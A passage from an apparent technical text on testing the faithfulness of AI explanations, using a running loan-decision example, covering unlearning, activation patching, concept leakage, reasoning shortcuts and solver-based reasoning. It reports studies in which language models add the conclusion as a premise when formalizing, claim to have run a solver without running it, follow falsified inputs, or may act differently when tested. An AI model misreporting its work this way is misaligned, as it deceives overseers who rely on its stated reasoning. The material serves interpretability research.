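Unlearning a step changed the answer for 22 to 71 per cent of chains, depending on the model and dataset. Adding mistakes to the chain usually changed fewer answers. With Llama 3 8B on difficult science questions, unlearning changed 40 per cent of answers and adding mistakes changed 16 per cent. Tests that edit the text may therefore miss reasoning that the model uses.

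A changed answer is good evidence that the content of the step mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, so Tutek and colleagues treat their pass rate as a lower bound. They also asked people to rate how strongly each step supported the answer. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effects, which suggests that readers are poor judges of which steps affect the model's answer.

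The altered copy answers without seeing the chain, so the test can also be used on explanations written after the decision. A bank could make its decision model unlearn a sentence from a refusal letter, provided that the model is a language model whose weights the bank can change. However, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that the test covers only knowledge that the text states. Unlearning a sentence about debts might reverse the denial even if the decision also depended on the applicant's district and the letter omits it.

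Tests disagree partly because a chain can contain a step that affects the answer and still leave out a hint that also affected it. Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler and unlearning tests to chains that did not mention an influential hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that the unlearning test could cover passed it in every setting, and up to 60 per cent passed the filler test.

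### Why text edits cannot test a separate module

When a separate module prints a rule chain after the decision, editing the chain cannot change that decision. The early-answering area is therefore exactly zero for network A, where the payments-and-debt chain is wrong, and for network B, where it is right. The score confirms that the module's output does not feed into the decision, which the builder already knew from the data-flow diagram, but it provides no evidence about whether the chain is accurate.

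A builder can also get a falsely reassuring result. Suppose a language model reads the printed chain and then restates the bank's decision. Editing the chain might change the restatement, but it would not affect the network that refused the loan.

Editing an explanation's text is informative when the explanation feeds into the output. Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, tested language models that grade a text and highlight passages to explain the grade. They altered the explanations and checked how this affected the final score. Several popular graders did not consistently produce faithful explanations.

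A builder can test a separate explanation module by changing the decision it receives or the network it is supposed to explain. The figures in the next three test procedures are invented except where a study is named.

### Swap the decision

In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended a choice they had not made. A builder can check whether an explanation module does the same:

1. Take 100 applications and record the network's decisions.
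2. Give the module each application twice, once with the real decision and once with the opposite one. Leave any feature scores or internal activity unchanged.
3. Allow the module to reply that it cannot support the decision, and count how often it does so.
4. Remove the sentences that state the decision from the remaining explanations, and ask readers how well each one supports its conclusion.

If the module can produce reasons for both "approve" and "deny" for the same applicant, those reasons do not explain why the network output one rather than the other. With a symbolic reasoner, the builder can count the applications for which it can derive both decisions from the knowledge base.

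A module's objection to the swapped decision may be based only on what banks normally do, so it does not prove that the module is faithful. The test is more useful on applicants for whom the network departs from credit policy. For example, network A denies an applicant from district D who has no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.20. A module that relies on credit policy will object to the real denial and defend the false approval, while one with good information about network A should defend the denial and object to the approval.

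A narrator given SHAP values has enough information to detect a swapped label. In the earlier example, an average output of 0.30 and scores of 0.25 and −0.15 gave a risk of 0.40, above the refusal threshold of 0.35. If the prompt labels this case "approved", the label is inconsistent with the numbers. In the published test with reversed signs, narrators followed most of the altered signs, which suggests that many would write the letter despite the inconsistency.

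### Replace the network

A network with random weights has learned nothing about lending. If a module gives the same explanations for it as for the trained network, the module is narrating. But the random network will make different decisions, so even a module that sees only the decision will change its text. The builder should therefore compare only applications that both networks decide the same way. A random network may deny almost everybody or almost nobody, which can leave few applications to compare.

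A second network with a known mechanism makes a better comparison. The builder can write networks A and B by hand, collect 100 applicants whom both deny, and have the module explain each denial under each network. A reader then guesses from each explanation which network was running. If the reader gets about 100 of 200 right, the explanations don't help distinguish the networks. If the reader gets 170 right, the explanations depend on the network, but they could still be wrong. Explanations that blamed debts under A and the district under B would be easy to sort even if those weren't the real causes. The builder must therefore also count how often the stated cause is the real one.

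This test is unnecessary for a module that receives only the application and the decision, because its explanations can differ only by chance. It is useful for modules that receive feature scores or activations.

Randomizing a language model's weights makes it produce gibberish, so altering the model's knowledge works better. In *A Causal Lens*, Zaman and Srivastava created pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. In one pair, both models answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it was led to treat her as a researcher and the other because it was led to treat her as a lawyer. Zaman and Srivastava used these pairs to evaluate faithfulness measures, but a builder could also use them to test an explanation module.

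### Plant a bias

To know the cause of some decisions in advance, a builder can plant a bias in the network. The builder edits the training records so that applicants from district D are always refused, then trains the network on the edited records. To confirm that the network learned the bias, the builder changes the district from D to E for 100 refused applicants and runs the network again. If 95 of the refusals reverse, the original explanations for those applicants should mention the district.

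The builder also needs a twin network trained on the unaltered records. If the district appears in 70 per cent of the module's explanations for the biased network and 10 per cent for the twin, the module is detecting some difference between the two networks. If the rate is 70 per cent for both, the module has not detected the planted bias.

The race-only classifiers that Slack and colleagues built are a published example of this test, and a narrator that relied on LIME's scores would have missed the planted cause. Those classifiers were designed to deceive LIME, but an ordinary planted bias is probably easier to find than one a network learns by itself, so a builder should include subtler biases, such as one that works through the applicant's employer or affects only people with late payments. The module's developers should not know which biases to expect.

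### Copy activity from one run into another

The tests so far check causes in the input or knowledge in the weights. The builder can check an intermediate step, such as "the debt burden is high", with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. He and colleagues used it on attention heads in their experiment with two names.

Suppose a network gives a 0.90 probability of denial to an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45. With a ratio of 0.20 and everything else the same, the probability is 0.30. The builder runs the low-debt application again, but sets one group of units to the values they had in the high-debt run. If the probability rises to 0.75, the patch has restored

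(0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.75

of the difference. Those units therefore carry information about debt that affects the decision.

This doesn't yet show that the units represent a "high debt burden" as the rule chain defines it. If they do, copying their activity from an applicant with a ratio of 0.41 should have the same effect as copying it from one with a ratio of 0.60, because both exceed the threshold of 0.40. Copying it from an applicant with a ratio of 0.39 should have no effect. Copying it from an applicant with the same debts in a different district should not change the decision either. If the effect instead rises smoothly with the ratio, the network uses debt but the printed threshold is wrong.

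Pan and colleagues describe related work on questions that require two facts. To name the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, a model could first identify Japan and then recall the yen, or associate Mount Fuji with the yen directly. Researchers used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt so that the model puts the activation's content into words. When models reasoned in two steps, they formed an internal representation of the intermediate item. On questions that allowed a shortcut, they bypassed that representation. Removing those questions reduced measured performance by nearly a factor of three.

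The survey also covers "back-patching", in which researchers copy activity from a later layer to an earlier one and run the remaining layers again. This corrected some answers where the model had computed the first fact in too late a layer to use it, which is evidence that the intermediate result affects the answer.

Barez and colleagues argue that only methods with internal access can detect such shortcuts, since the written reasoning may be coherent throughout. But patching mixes two runs, and the mixture may be a state that the network never reaches naturally. The same objection applies to edited text. A patch may also have little effect, even though the stated step was real, if another part of the network can take over.

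### Translating activity into text

Patching tests a step that somebody has already proposed. Tools such as natural language autoencoders can suggest causes that nobody thought to look for, but Chen found that their descriptions can include unsupported details, so a builder still has to check each suggestion.

The builder of a loan module can use the translated text as a lead. If the text mentions the applicant's district, the builder can change the district and see whether the decision changes. The district may still matter even if the text doesn't mention it. The builder can also run the translator on networks with planted biases to see how often it finds them.

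### Testing the tests

A faithfulness test needs validation against explanations whose accuracy is already known. Zaman and Srivastava's edited models provide such explanations. For the model that treats Rihanna as a researcher, "she is a researcher" is the true reason for answering no, and "she is a lawyer" is false. The study scores each measure by its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the true explanation scores higher / all pairs

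Random scoring would give about 0.50. The table shows results from the first version of the study for three kinds of question and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
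| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The filler test did best for Qwen on simple facts, but for Gemma it usually scored the false explanation higher. *CASE* cites the study as showing that filler and early answering are among the most reliable measures, which fits Qwen's results on facts but not Gemma's. Paraphrasing gave the most consistent results, though they were never far above chance. No measure significantly beat chance on questions that needed several steps.

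These scores depend on recording how far the answer's probability moves. When the filler test recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, its diagnosticity on facts fell from 0.82 to 0.008. Most pairs were presumably ties, which count as failures, so the drop does not mean that the test scored false explanations higher. Builders should record probabilities where they can.

The study also shows how hard it is to be sure which explanation is true. In a fourth task, on analogies, the edited models assigned the supposedly true explanation a higher probability than the false one less than half the time. The edits had probably failed, so a measure's low score on this task may not reflect a flaw in the measure.

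Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, tested faithfulness measures without editing models. They designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place, and used this to label the faithfulness of 3,066 reasoning chains from 10 models. Most measures performed close to chance, and did worse on longer chains. The best measure for whole chains scored a faithful chain higher than an unfaithful one 70 per cent of the time. For individual steps, the best result was 59 per cent, from a different measure.

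Human labels are easier to collect but less trustworthy. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports how well measures agree with labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On logic questions, adding mistakes scored between 0.06 and 0.30 for four models, and early answering scored between −0.15 and 0.13. But a low score may be due to incorrect labels, because people cannot see how a model reached its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound for this reason.

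A measure of faithfulness can find a statistically significant difference between two models and still rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures on two models whose relative faithfulness the researchers could predict. All the measures distinguished the models, but one ranked them in the opposite order to the prediction.

The tests also seem to measure different properties. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one text-editing test at a time and then ran the others. Scores on the other tests improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Training on the unlearning test improved other scores more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. A model trained to pass one test may still fail another, so a builder should keep some tests out of training.

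Tests for modules that explain tabular decisions, such as loans, have the same problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that measures for such explanations disagree with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the known answers in validation studies are still specific to particular tasks and constructions. It is safest to validate a test on the bank's own kind of data. A useful test should pass the payments-and-debt chain for network B and fail it for network A.

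The table lists the arrangements in which each test can give information about accuracy. A language model that explains an answer it has already given belongs in the middle column.

| Test | Module receives only the input and the decision | Module also receives feature scores, many outputs or internal activity | Text comes before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the input or add a hint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
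| Cut, corrupt, reword or replace the text | No, the decision is already fixed | No, the decision is already fixed | Yes |
| Unlearn a stated step | Only if the decision model is a language model with accessible weights | Same condition | Same condition |
| Swap the decision | Yes | Yes | No, there is no decision to swap yet |
| Replace the network but keep the decision | No, the result is known in advance | Yes | Yes |
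| Plant a bias | No, the module can name it only by luck | Yes | Yes |
| Patch activations | Yes, with access to the network's activity | Yes, with the same access | Yes, with the same access |

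## Making the rule chain produce the decision

Tests can show that a module narrates, but they can't fix it. A builder who controls the whole system can instead compute the decision from the stated reasons. If x is the application, r the reasons and y the decision, the data flow is x → r → y, with no direct path from x to y. Changing the reasons can then change the decision.

This design ensures only that the reasons r produce the decision. A network still has to produce r from the input x, and the design doesn't explain why it produces those reasons and not others.

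### Let the network choose a rule

Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, presented a design of this kind in 2022 called SELOR. It takes an existing network and replaces the last layer, which would normally output a class. The new layer outputs a rule, one condition at a time, and every condition has to be true of the input. For a restaurant review, the rule might be that the text contains both "awesome" and "tasty". The rule then determines the class:

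p(y | x, b) = Σ p(y | α) × p(α | x, b)

Here α is the rule's set of conditions, b stands for people's requirements for a rule, such as its maximum length, and the sum runs over all possible rules. In practice SELOR draws a single rule, so the reader gets one explanation. Lee and colleagues require that p(y | α) not contain the input x, because the model could otherwise predict from x and ignore the rule.

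SELOR estimates p(y | α) from the training records:

p(y | α) ≈ (n(α, y) + β) / (n(α) + Kβ)

n(α) is the number of records that satisfy the conditions, n(α, y) is the number of those with outcome y, K is the number of possible outcomes, and β makes the estimate more cautious when there are few records. Suppose 400 past applicants had at least two late payments and a debt ratio above 0.40, and the bank denied 360 of them. With β = 1, the rule gives a probability of denial of 361/402, or about 0.90. A rule that fits only two past applicants, both denied, gives 3/4. A second network learns to approximate these figures, because there are far too many possible rules to count the records for each.

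SELOR performed almost as well on average as the ordinary networks. Over five combinations of dataset and network, it scored 77.97 and they scored 77.98 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. SELOR was two points worse on one clickbait detection test and almost two points better at predicting income. Training the second network added 25 to 35 minutes per dataset. The rules are narrow: the one about "awesome" and "tasty" covers 0.37 per cent of reviews, so nobody could learn the model's general policy by reading a few rules.

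Because the rule produces the prediction, a user can correct the model by banning a condition from its rules. Lee and colleagues banned the word "vegas" for 169 reviews whose rules had used it. Accuracy rose from 89.9 to 90.5 per cent, and average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

SELOR doesn't explain why the network chose a particular rule. Suppose two rules fit our loan applicant. The payments-and-debt rule gives a 0.90 probability of denial, and a rule about her savings gives 0.15. The network could choose the first rule for people in district D and the second for everyone else. Each decision would follow from its printed rule, but the district would determine which rule was used. Training may encourage this if past outcomes depended on the district, because it rewards the network for choosing rules that give the recorded outcome a high probability. To test for this, the builder should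 change only the district and check whether the chosen rule changes.

### Decide from named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first scores a list of concepts people have named in advance, and a simpler component decides from those scores. A bank's network might score "poor payment record" and "high debt burden" from an applicant's statements and letters. If the debt score is wrong, a loan officer can correct it and get a new decision. But somebody has to choose the concepts and usually label many examples of each, and the decision can't use anything missing from the list.

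The model does not explain why it scored a concept as it did. The network described earlier, which set both flags for everyone in district D, would fit this design. A concept model can also mislead even when it gets every concept right, because a score such as 0.83 can carry more information than the concept's name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage.

Suppose half of a bank's past applicants had high debts, and half of each debt group lived in district D. Loan officers refused only the people with high debts who lived in D. A network trained on these records could score "high debt burden" as follows:

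| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 0.10 | Approve |
| High debts, other district | 0.80 | Approve |
| High debts, district D | 0.95 | Deny |

With a cut-off of 0.50, the network classifies everyone's debts correctly. But the component that makes the loan decision has learned to deny loans only when the debt score is above 0.90, so it uses the score as a proxy for where people live, while a refusal letter would mention only debts.

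*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures this kind of leakage for each concept with the formula

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted score, c the concept's true value and y the recorded outcome. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is the amount of that uncertainty that knowing the score or the true value removes. In the example, knowing whether someone's debts are high removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty and knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

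Published figures are lower. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept as a list of numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version, each from a single training run. A fourth type scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so low leakage is useful evidence only when the concepts produce the decision.

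Another check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the model. The concepts then mean nothing, so a model that still predicts well must be passing information through them in some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a second one, which replaces the predicted concepts with their true values. Accuracy drops in the second test if the model relied on anything else in the scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but LF-CBM, an existing type, leaked strongly because its final component reads class information from continuous concept scores.

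The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the decision, as in the "hard" concept models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the loan example, 0.80 and 0.95 both become "yes", so the score no longer carries information about the district. The model then reproduces the past refusals less accurately, which the bank should want here. In other applications, the lost information may be legitimate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that several designs deliberately give the final component a second input that bypasses the concepts, and that removing this input can substantially lower performance.

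A long list of concepts weakens the bottleneck as well. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes in a network's d-dimensional internal representation, a number of random concepts proportional to d will usually preserve that separation. A model with several hundred well-named concepts may therefore be accurate even if the names are meaningless. The paper proposes arranging the decision as a tree and giving each branching point only a few concepts of its own.

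### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive, so many developers supply only the rules and the final answers, and the network learns the concepts during training. This can lead to a reasoning shortcut, where the system achieves the best possible score on its training data using concepts that don't match their names. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study this failure in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

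In their main example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car every time it should. If asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, the system would cite a red light that wasn't there. Rounding the scores would not help, because the concept itself is wrong.

Such shortcuts can easily outnumber the correct solution. There are four possible scenes: an empty road, a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The network gives each scene one of the four corresponding descriptions, and the rule turns the description into "stop" or "go". The empty road has to get the right description, since every other one leads to "stop". But each of the remaining scenes can get any of the three descriptions that lead to "stop". This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to drive perfectly, of which 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues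 generalise the count to

number of solutions = Σ 1[rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data],

where g is the true description of a scene, α is a way of assigning descriptions, and the sum runs over all such ways. The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

More training data can't remove these shortcuts, because the count already includes all four scenes, but a second task can remove most of them. Suppose the same network also has to guide an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The scene with only a red light now has one acceptable description, and the two scenes with pedestrians have two each, so the number of solutions falls from 27 to four. The three remaining shortcuts misreport the light only when a pedestrian is present, and a few labelled examples of those scenes would rule them out.

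If training leaves out the second task, the danger appears only when someone reuses the concepts. An ambulance using the car's network could mistake a pedestrian for a red light, which it is allowed to run, and drive on.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which a network receives two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. It can read every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. A bank that denied loans for either late payments or high debts could have the same problem. A network that learned only from the bank's decisions could confuse the two concepts without making a wrong decision, and the refusal letter would tell someone to pay off debts when late payments were the problem.

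Builders can look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) turn the rules into a constraint problem and check whether more than one assignment of concepts satisfies them. They prove that shortcuts can remain even when no two concept values can be swapped. If the check finds alternatives, a repair program adds constraints until only the intended assignment is left. The check is coNP-complete, so it may be too slow for large sets of rules.

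*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known remedies for shortcuts, including concept labels, extra tasks, edited rules and labelled prototypes. It concludes that a different architecture is not enough to avoid shortcuts, and that finding effective remedies without a significant labelling cost remains an open problem. For a high-stakes system, it is probably best to pay for at least some concept labels and keep part of them for testing.

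### Have a solver compute the answer

A language model can write its reasons as a program and leave the answer to a solver, meaning software that executes the program or derives its logical consequences. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had the model break a question into smaller ones in English and write code for each. For example, when asked how many cars are in a car park that starts with three and gains two, the model writes a short Python program, and a Python interpreter runs it and returns five.

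The table shows accuracy in per cent on five of their ten datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model that is long out of date.

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| General knowledge in several steps | 72.5 | 63.0 |

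The solver was necessary for mathematics. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points when Lyu and colleagues let Codex state the answer itself after writing its program. Results were worse on general knowledge questions, partly because Codex often made mistakes in Datalog, the logic language it had to use. Many of those questions are also hard because they require facts that a solver can't supply.

To decide whether a pear would sink in water, for instance, the language model supplies the two densities and the solver compares them. The comparison is reliable, but the densities may be wrong. Codex correctly answered that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its chain included the false claim that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. When answers to general knowledge questions were correct, human raters judged only two thirds of the chains behind them fully correct,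 compared with over 90 per cent in mathematics.

These chains are faithful in the sense that executing them produced the answer, but they don't explain why the model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this translation step remains opaque. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

The opaque step matters for a bank because a model that reads the application while writing the program can adapt the program to the applicant. It could set the debt limit at 0.40 for people in district D and 0.50 for others, and each program would look reasonable. The bank should have the model translate its written policy once, without any application in the prompt, and run the same program for everybody. A person can then check the translation line by line, for example that "two or more late payments" didn't become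 "more than two".

### Programs that run but mean something else

Newer systems add ways to repair faulty programs. *SymbolLKG* (2026) returns the solver's error messages to the language model until the code runs or the time limit expires. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes some of the logical constraints when a translation contains errors or the question has no unique answer. A bank that used the second method would have to disclose which constraints it had relaxed, because the decision might no longer follow from the full policy.

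An error message helps only when a program doesn't run. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of one system's translations, but only 57.7 per cent of the system's translations matched the original statement. Lean's feedback helped more than any other tool, but nearly half of the additional code that Lean accepted failed the check on meaning. Translation is improving, however. A review of 54 rejected translations from two more recent models attributed only 4 of the rejections to actual translation errors.

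A valid proof can also start from a premise that nobody supplied. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and solve. When the models translated and solved a problem in one pass, they usually reported failure or uncertainty if they couldn't find a proof. In another arrangement, they had to settle the premises before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 then added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases Kim and colleagues analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself.

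A program can detect such additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to find because they occurred in the original translation. In one single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a second language model checked the translation and missed the error.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to check a rule's translation into logic without a correct answer to compare it with. A language model translates the rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a mistake in the first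 translation could survive the round trip. For example, "A design that Max adores" would probably be translated into the same wrong formula both times.

The solver may also never run. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models whether clauses from confidentiality agreements implied a statement, contradicted it or left it open. Each model translated the text into logic. In one condition, the researchers ran the solver Z3 on the translation. In another, they told the model to get the verdict by running Z3 itself, and all five models gave verdicts without running it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering".

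The verdicts that bypassed the solver were more accurate for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0 per cent of the time this way and 74.5 per cent with the solver. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 64.2 and 45.3 per cent. The solver often left a question undecided because the translation lacked an assumption, while the models tended to supply the missing assumption themselves. A reader therefore can't tell from accuracy whether the displayed logic produced the answer. A builder should run the solver outside the language model, take the decision directly from its output and keep the log.

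*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports the two usual figures, how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer. The Karachi question shows why a person also needs to read a sample of the programs.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a reader can follow the model itself. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

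The first step is too strong, because an explanation can omit details and still get the causes right, as Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness allows. But a bank with a separate module has to keep testing whether the module's explanations identify the causes correctly, and most of the available tests are weak. If a rule list makes the decisions itself instead of serving as a surrogate, fidelity is no longer in question.

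For data in tables, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin against the usual objection that the bank's decisions would get worse if the rule chain produced them. *Neural Reasoning Networks*, by Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, describes networks in which every unit computes a graded "and" or "or". If two conditions have truth values of 0.9 and 0.8 and equal weights of 1, the "and" unit subtracts each value's shortfall from 1 and gets 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. After training, a program converts the units that apply to a case into a list of conditions in English. On 22 tabular datasets, these networks, with only about 1,000 parameters, performed about as well as random forests and XGBoost, two standard black-box methods, with no statistically significant difference.

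An average over 22 datasets doesn't guarantee the same result for one bank, so a bank should run the comparison on its own records. Unless that comparison shows a substantial loss in performance, a black box with an explanation module is hard to justify for ordinary loan applications.

The argument is weaker for text and images, where a network has to detect the concepts before any rule can apply. Leakage and reasoning shortcuts then return, and accuracy can also fall, as it did on the general knowledge questions. Interpretable models can also become too large to read. Carrow and colleagues point out that networks of logic gates may grow so complex that people can inspect them but not understand them.

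Adding symbols to a network does not by itself make it interpretable. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, classified 191 studies that combined neural networks with symbolic methods. In 74, both the representation linking the two parts and the decision process were implicit. In another 110 they were only partly explicit, leaving seven that were more explicit. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbolic part takes part directly in learning or inference, which would exclude a reasoner that only explains a finished decision. They also list recurring drawbacks, including extra computation and guarantees that cover only part of the system.

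### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Some decisions don't fit a rule list or a program, and a bank may still want a language model to make them and explain them in prose. Developers can then train the model so that its explanations match its behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the general objective as

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ].

L(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ does its ordinary task. φ is 0 when a set of the model's outputs is consistent and −1 when it isn't. E is the average over many such sets, and λ controls how much consistency counts. Suppose the model writes that it would have approved an applicant if she had no late payments. To check this, the trainer removes the late payments and runs the application again. If 30 of 100 such statements are false, the average of φ is −0.30.

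Without the first term, a model could be perfectly consistent by denying everyone and predicting that it will. Training can also close the gap between the explanation and the decisions by changing either one. An engineer looking for faults needs the explanation to change, while a bank whose letters state its actual credit policy may prefer to change the decisions.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this approach to reasoning that comes before the answer, using predictions of how the model would respond to altered questions. Its default prompt tells the model to make sure the reasoning supports the final answer, but a model could do that by writing a good justification. Another version of the prompt quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness and warns against leaving out anything causally important.

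Unlike the penalty in Google's training run, this reward depends on what the model does, not on whether its reasons look acceptable. But if the trainer never changes the district, the model can omit it from its reasons without losing reward. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. The gains may not carry over to other tests of faithfulness, as Sun and colleagues found with text-editing tests.

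Rewarding explanations for making decisions predictable can also encourage generic explanations, since explanations by a different model did nearly as well in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. A trainer could subtract the score that another model's explanation earns and reward only the difference, though that difference may be too small and noisy to train on. The builder should also keep some kinds of edit, such as changes of district or employer, out of training and use them only for testing.

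## Deciding what the explanation may be used for

The builder should decide what an explanation will be used for before choosing the tests, because an explanation that is good enough for one reader may mislead another. For example, a trainee can learn credit policy from a loan refusal letter, and a loan officer can use the same letter to decide whether to overrule the network. Engineers may read it to find a fault, applicants to find grounds to object, and regulators for reassurance.

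### What each use requires

If the payments-and-debt chain is used to teach a course on lending, it only has to be right about lending, and a credit specialist can check that by reading it. It doesn't matter whether the bank runs network A or network B, as long as the course doesn't present the chain as the network's reason. To find out whether the chain teaches anything, the developer can have some trainees study it, then test them on new applications alongside a group that never saw it.

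When a loan officer makes the final decision, the builder needs evidence about how explanations affect the officer's decisions, and an overall accuracy figure can hide harm the explanations cause. Suppose officers review 100 applications and the network's recommendation is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, they accept 72 of the right recommendations and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 82 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 78 of the right ones but reject only 4 of the wrong ones, so they still decide 82 cases correctly. A trial should therefore report results for right and wrong recommendations separately. It should also give one group of officers explanations written for other applicants, to check whether the content matters.

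An engineer can work with an unreliable explanation if she treats it as a lead and tests it. Otherwise she can end up looking in the wrong part of the system. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the text would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification. The relevant test is to correct the named cause, which should remove the fault if the cause is real, including in cases the engineer has not yet examined.

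An applicant who contests a refusal needs the right reason for her own case, and explanations that are right on average may be wrong for her. If removing the stated causes reverses 95 per cent of refusals, 50 of every 1,000 refused applicants could fix everything their letters mention and still be refused. The bank has the network, so it can test each letter before sending it by editing the applicant's data, including fields the letter leaves out, and rerunning the decision. If the decision does not respond as the letter implies, it is safer to withdraw the refusal and have a loan officer decide the application afresh than to have the officer rewrite the letter. The officer doesn't know the network's reason either and would only produce another narration.

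Certifying safety usually means showing that something does not happen, for example that the district never affects a decision. To test this, the bank can pick 300 applications at random and change only the district in each. Suppose no decision changes. If the district affected 1 per cent of such decisions, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the bank can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1 per cent. Three hundred letters that do not mention the district would be no evidence, since a module that only cites credit policy would never mention it. The test covers only the direct effect of that one field on applications like those in the sample. It does not cover the employer field, which may reveal where people live, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

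A safety team may also want to read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, in which case it needs to know how often the reasoning reveals problems the team has planted. If that rate is low, finding no signs of trouble is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What narratives do to readers' judgement

Researchers who study narrators mostly grade the text. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether the text helped with a task. Their decision model forecast a French household's electricity use one week ahead, based on its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote narratives of the forecasts and their SHAP values for 60 test weeks. In an earlier study, narratives by these two models had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility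 and coherence. In the 2026 study, the same two models also stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgments.

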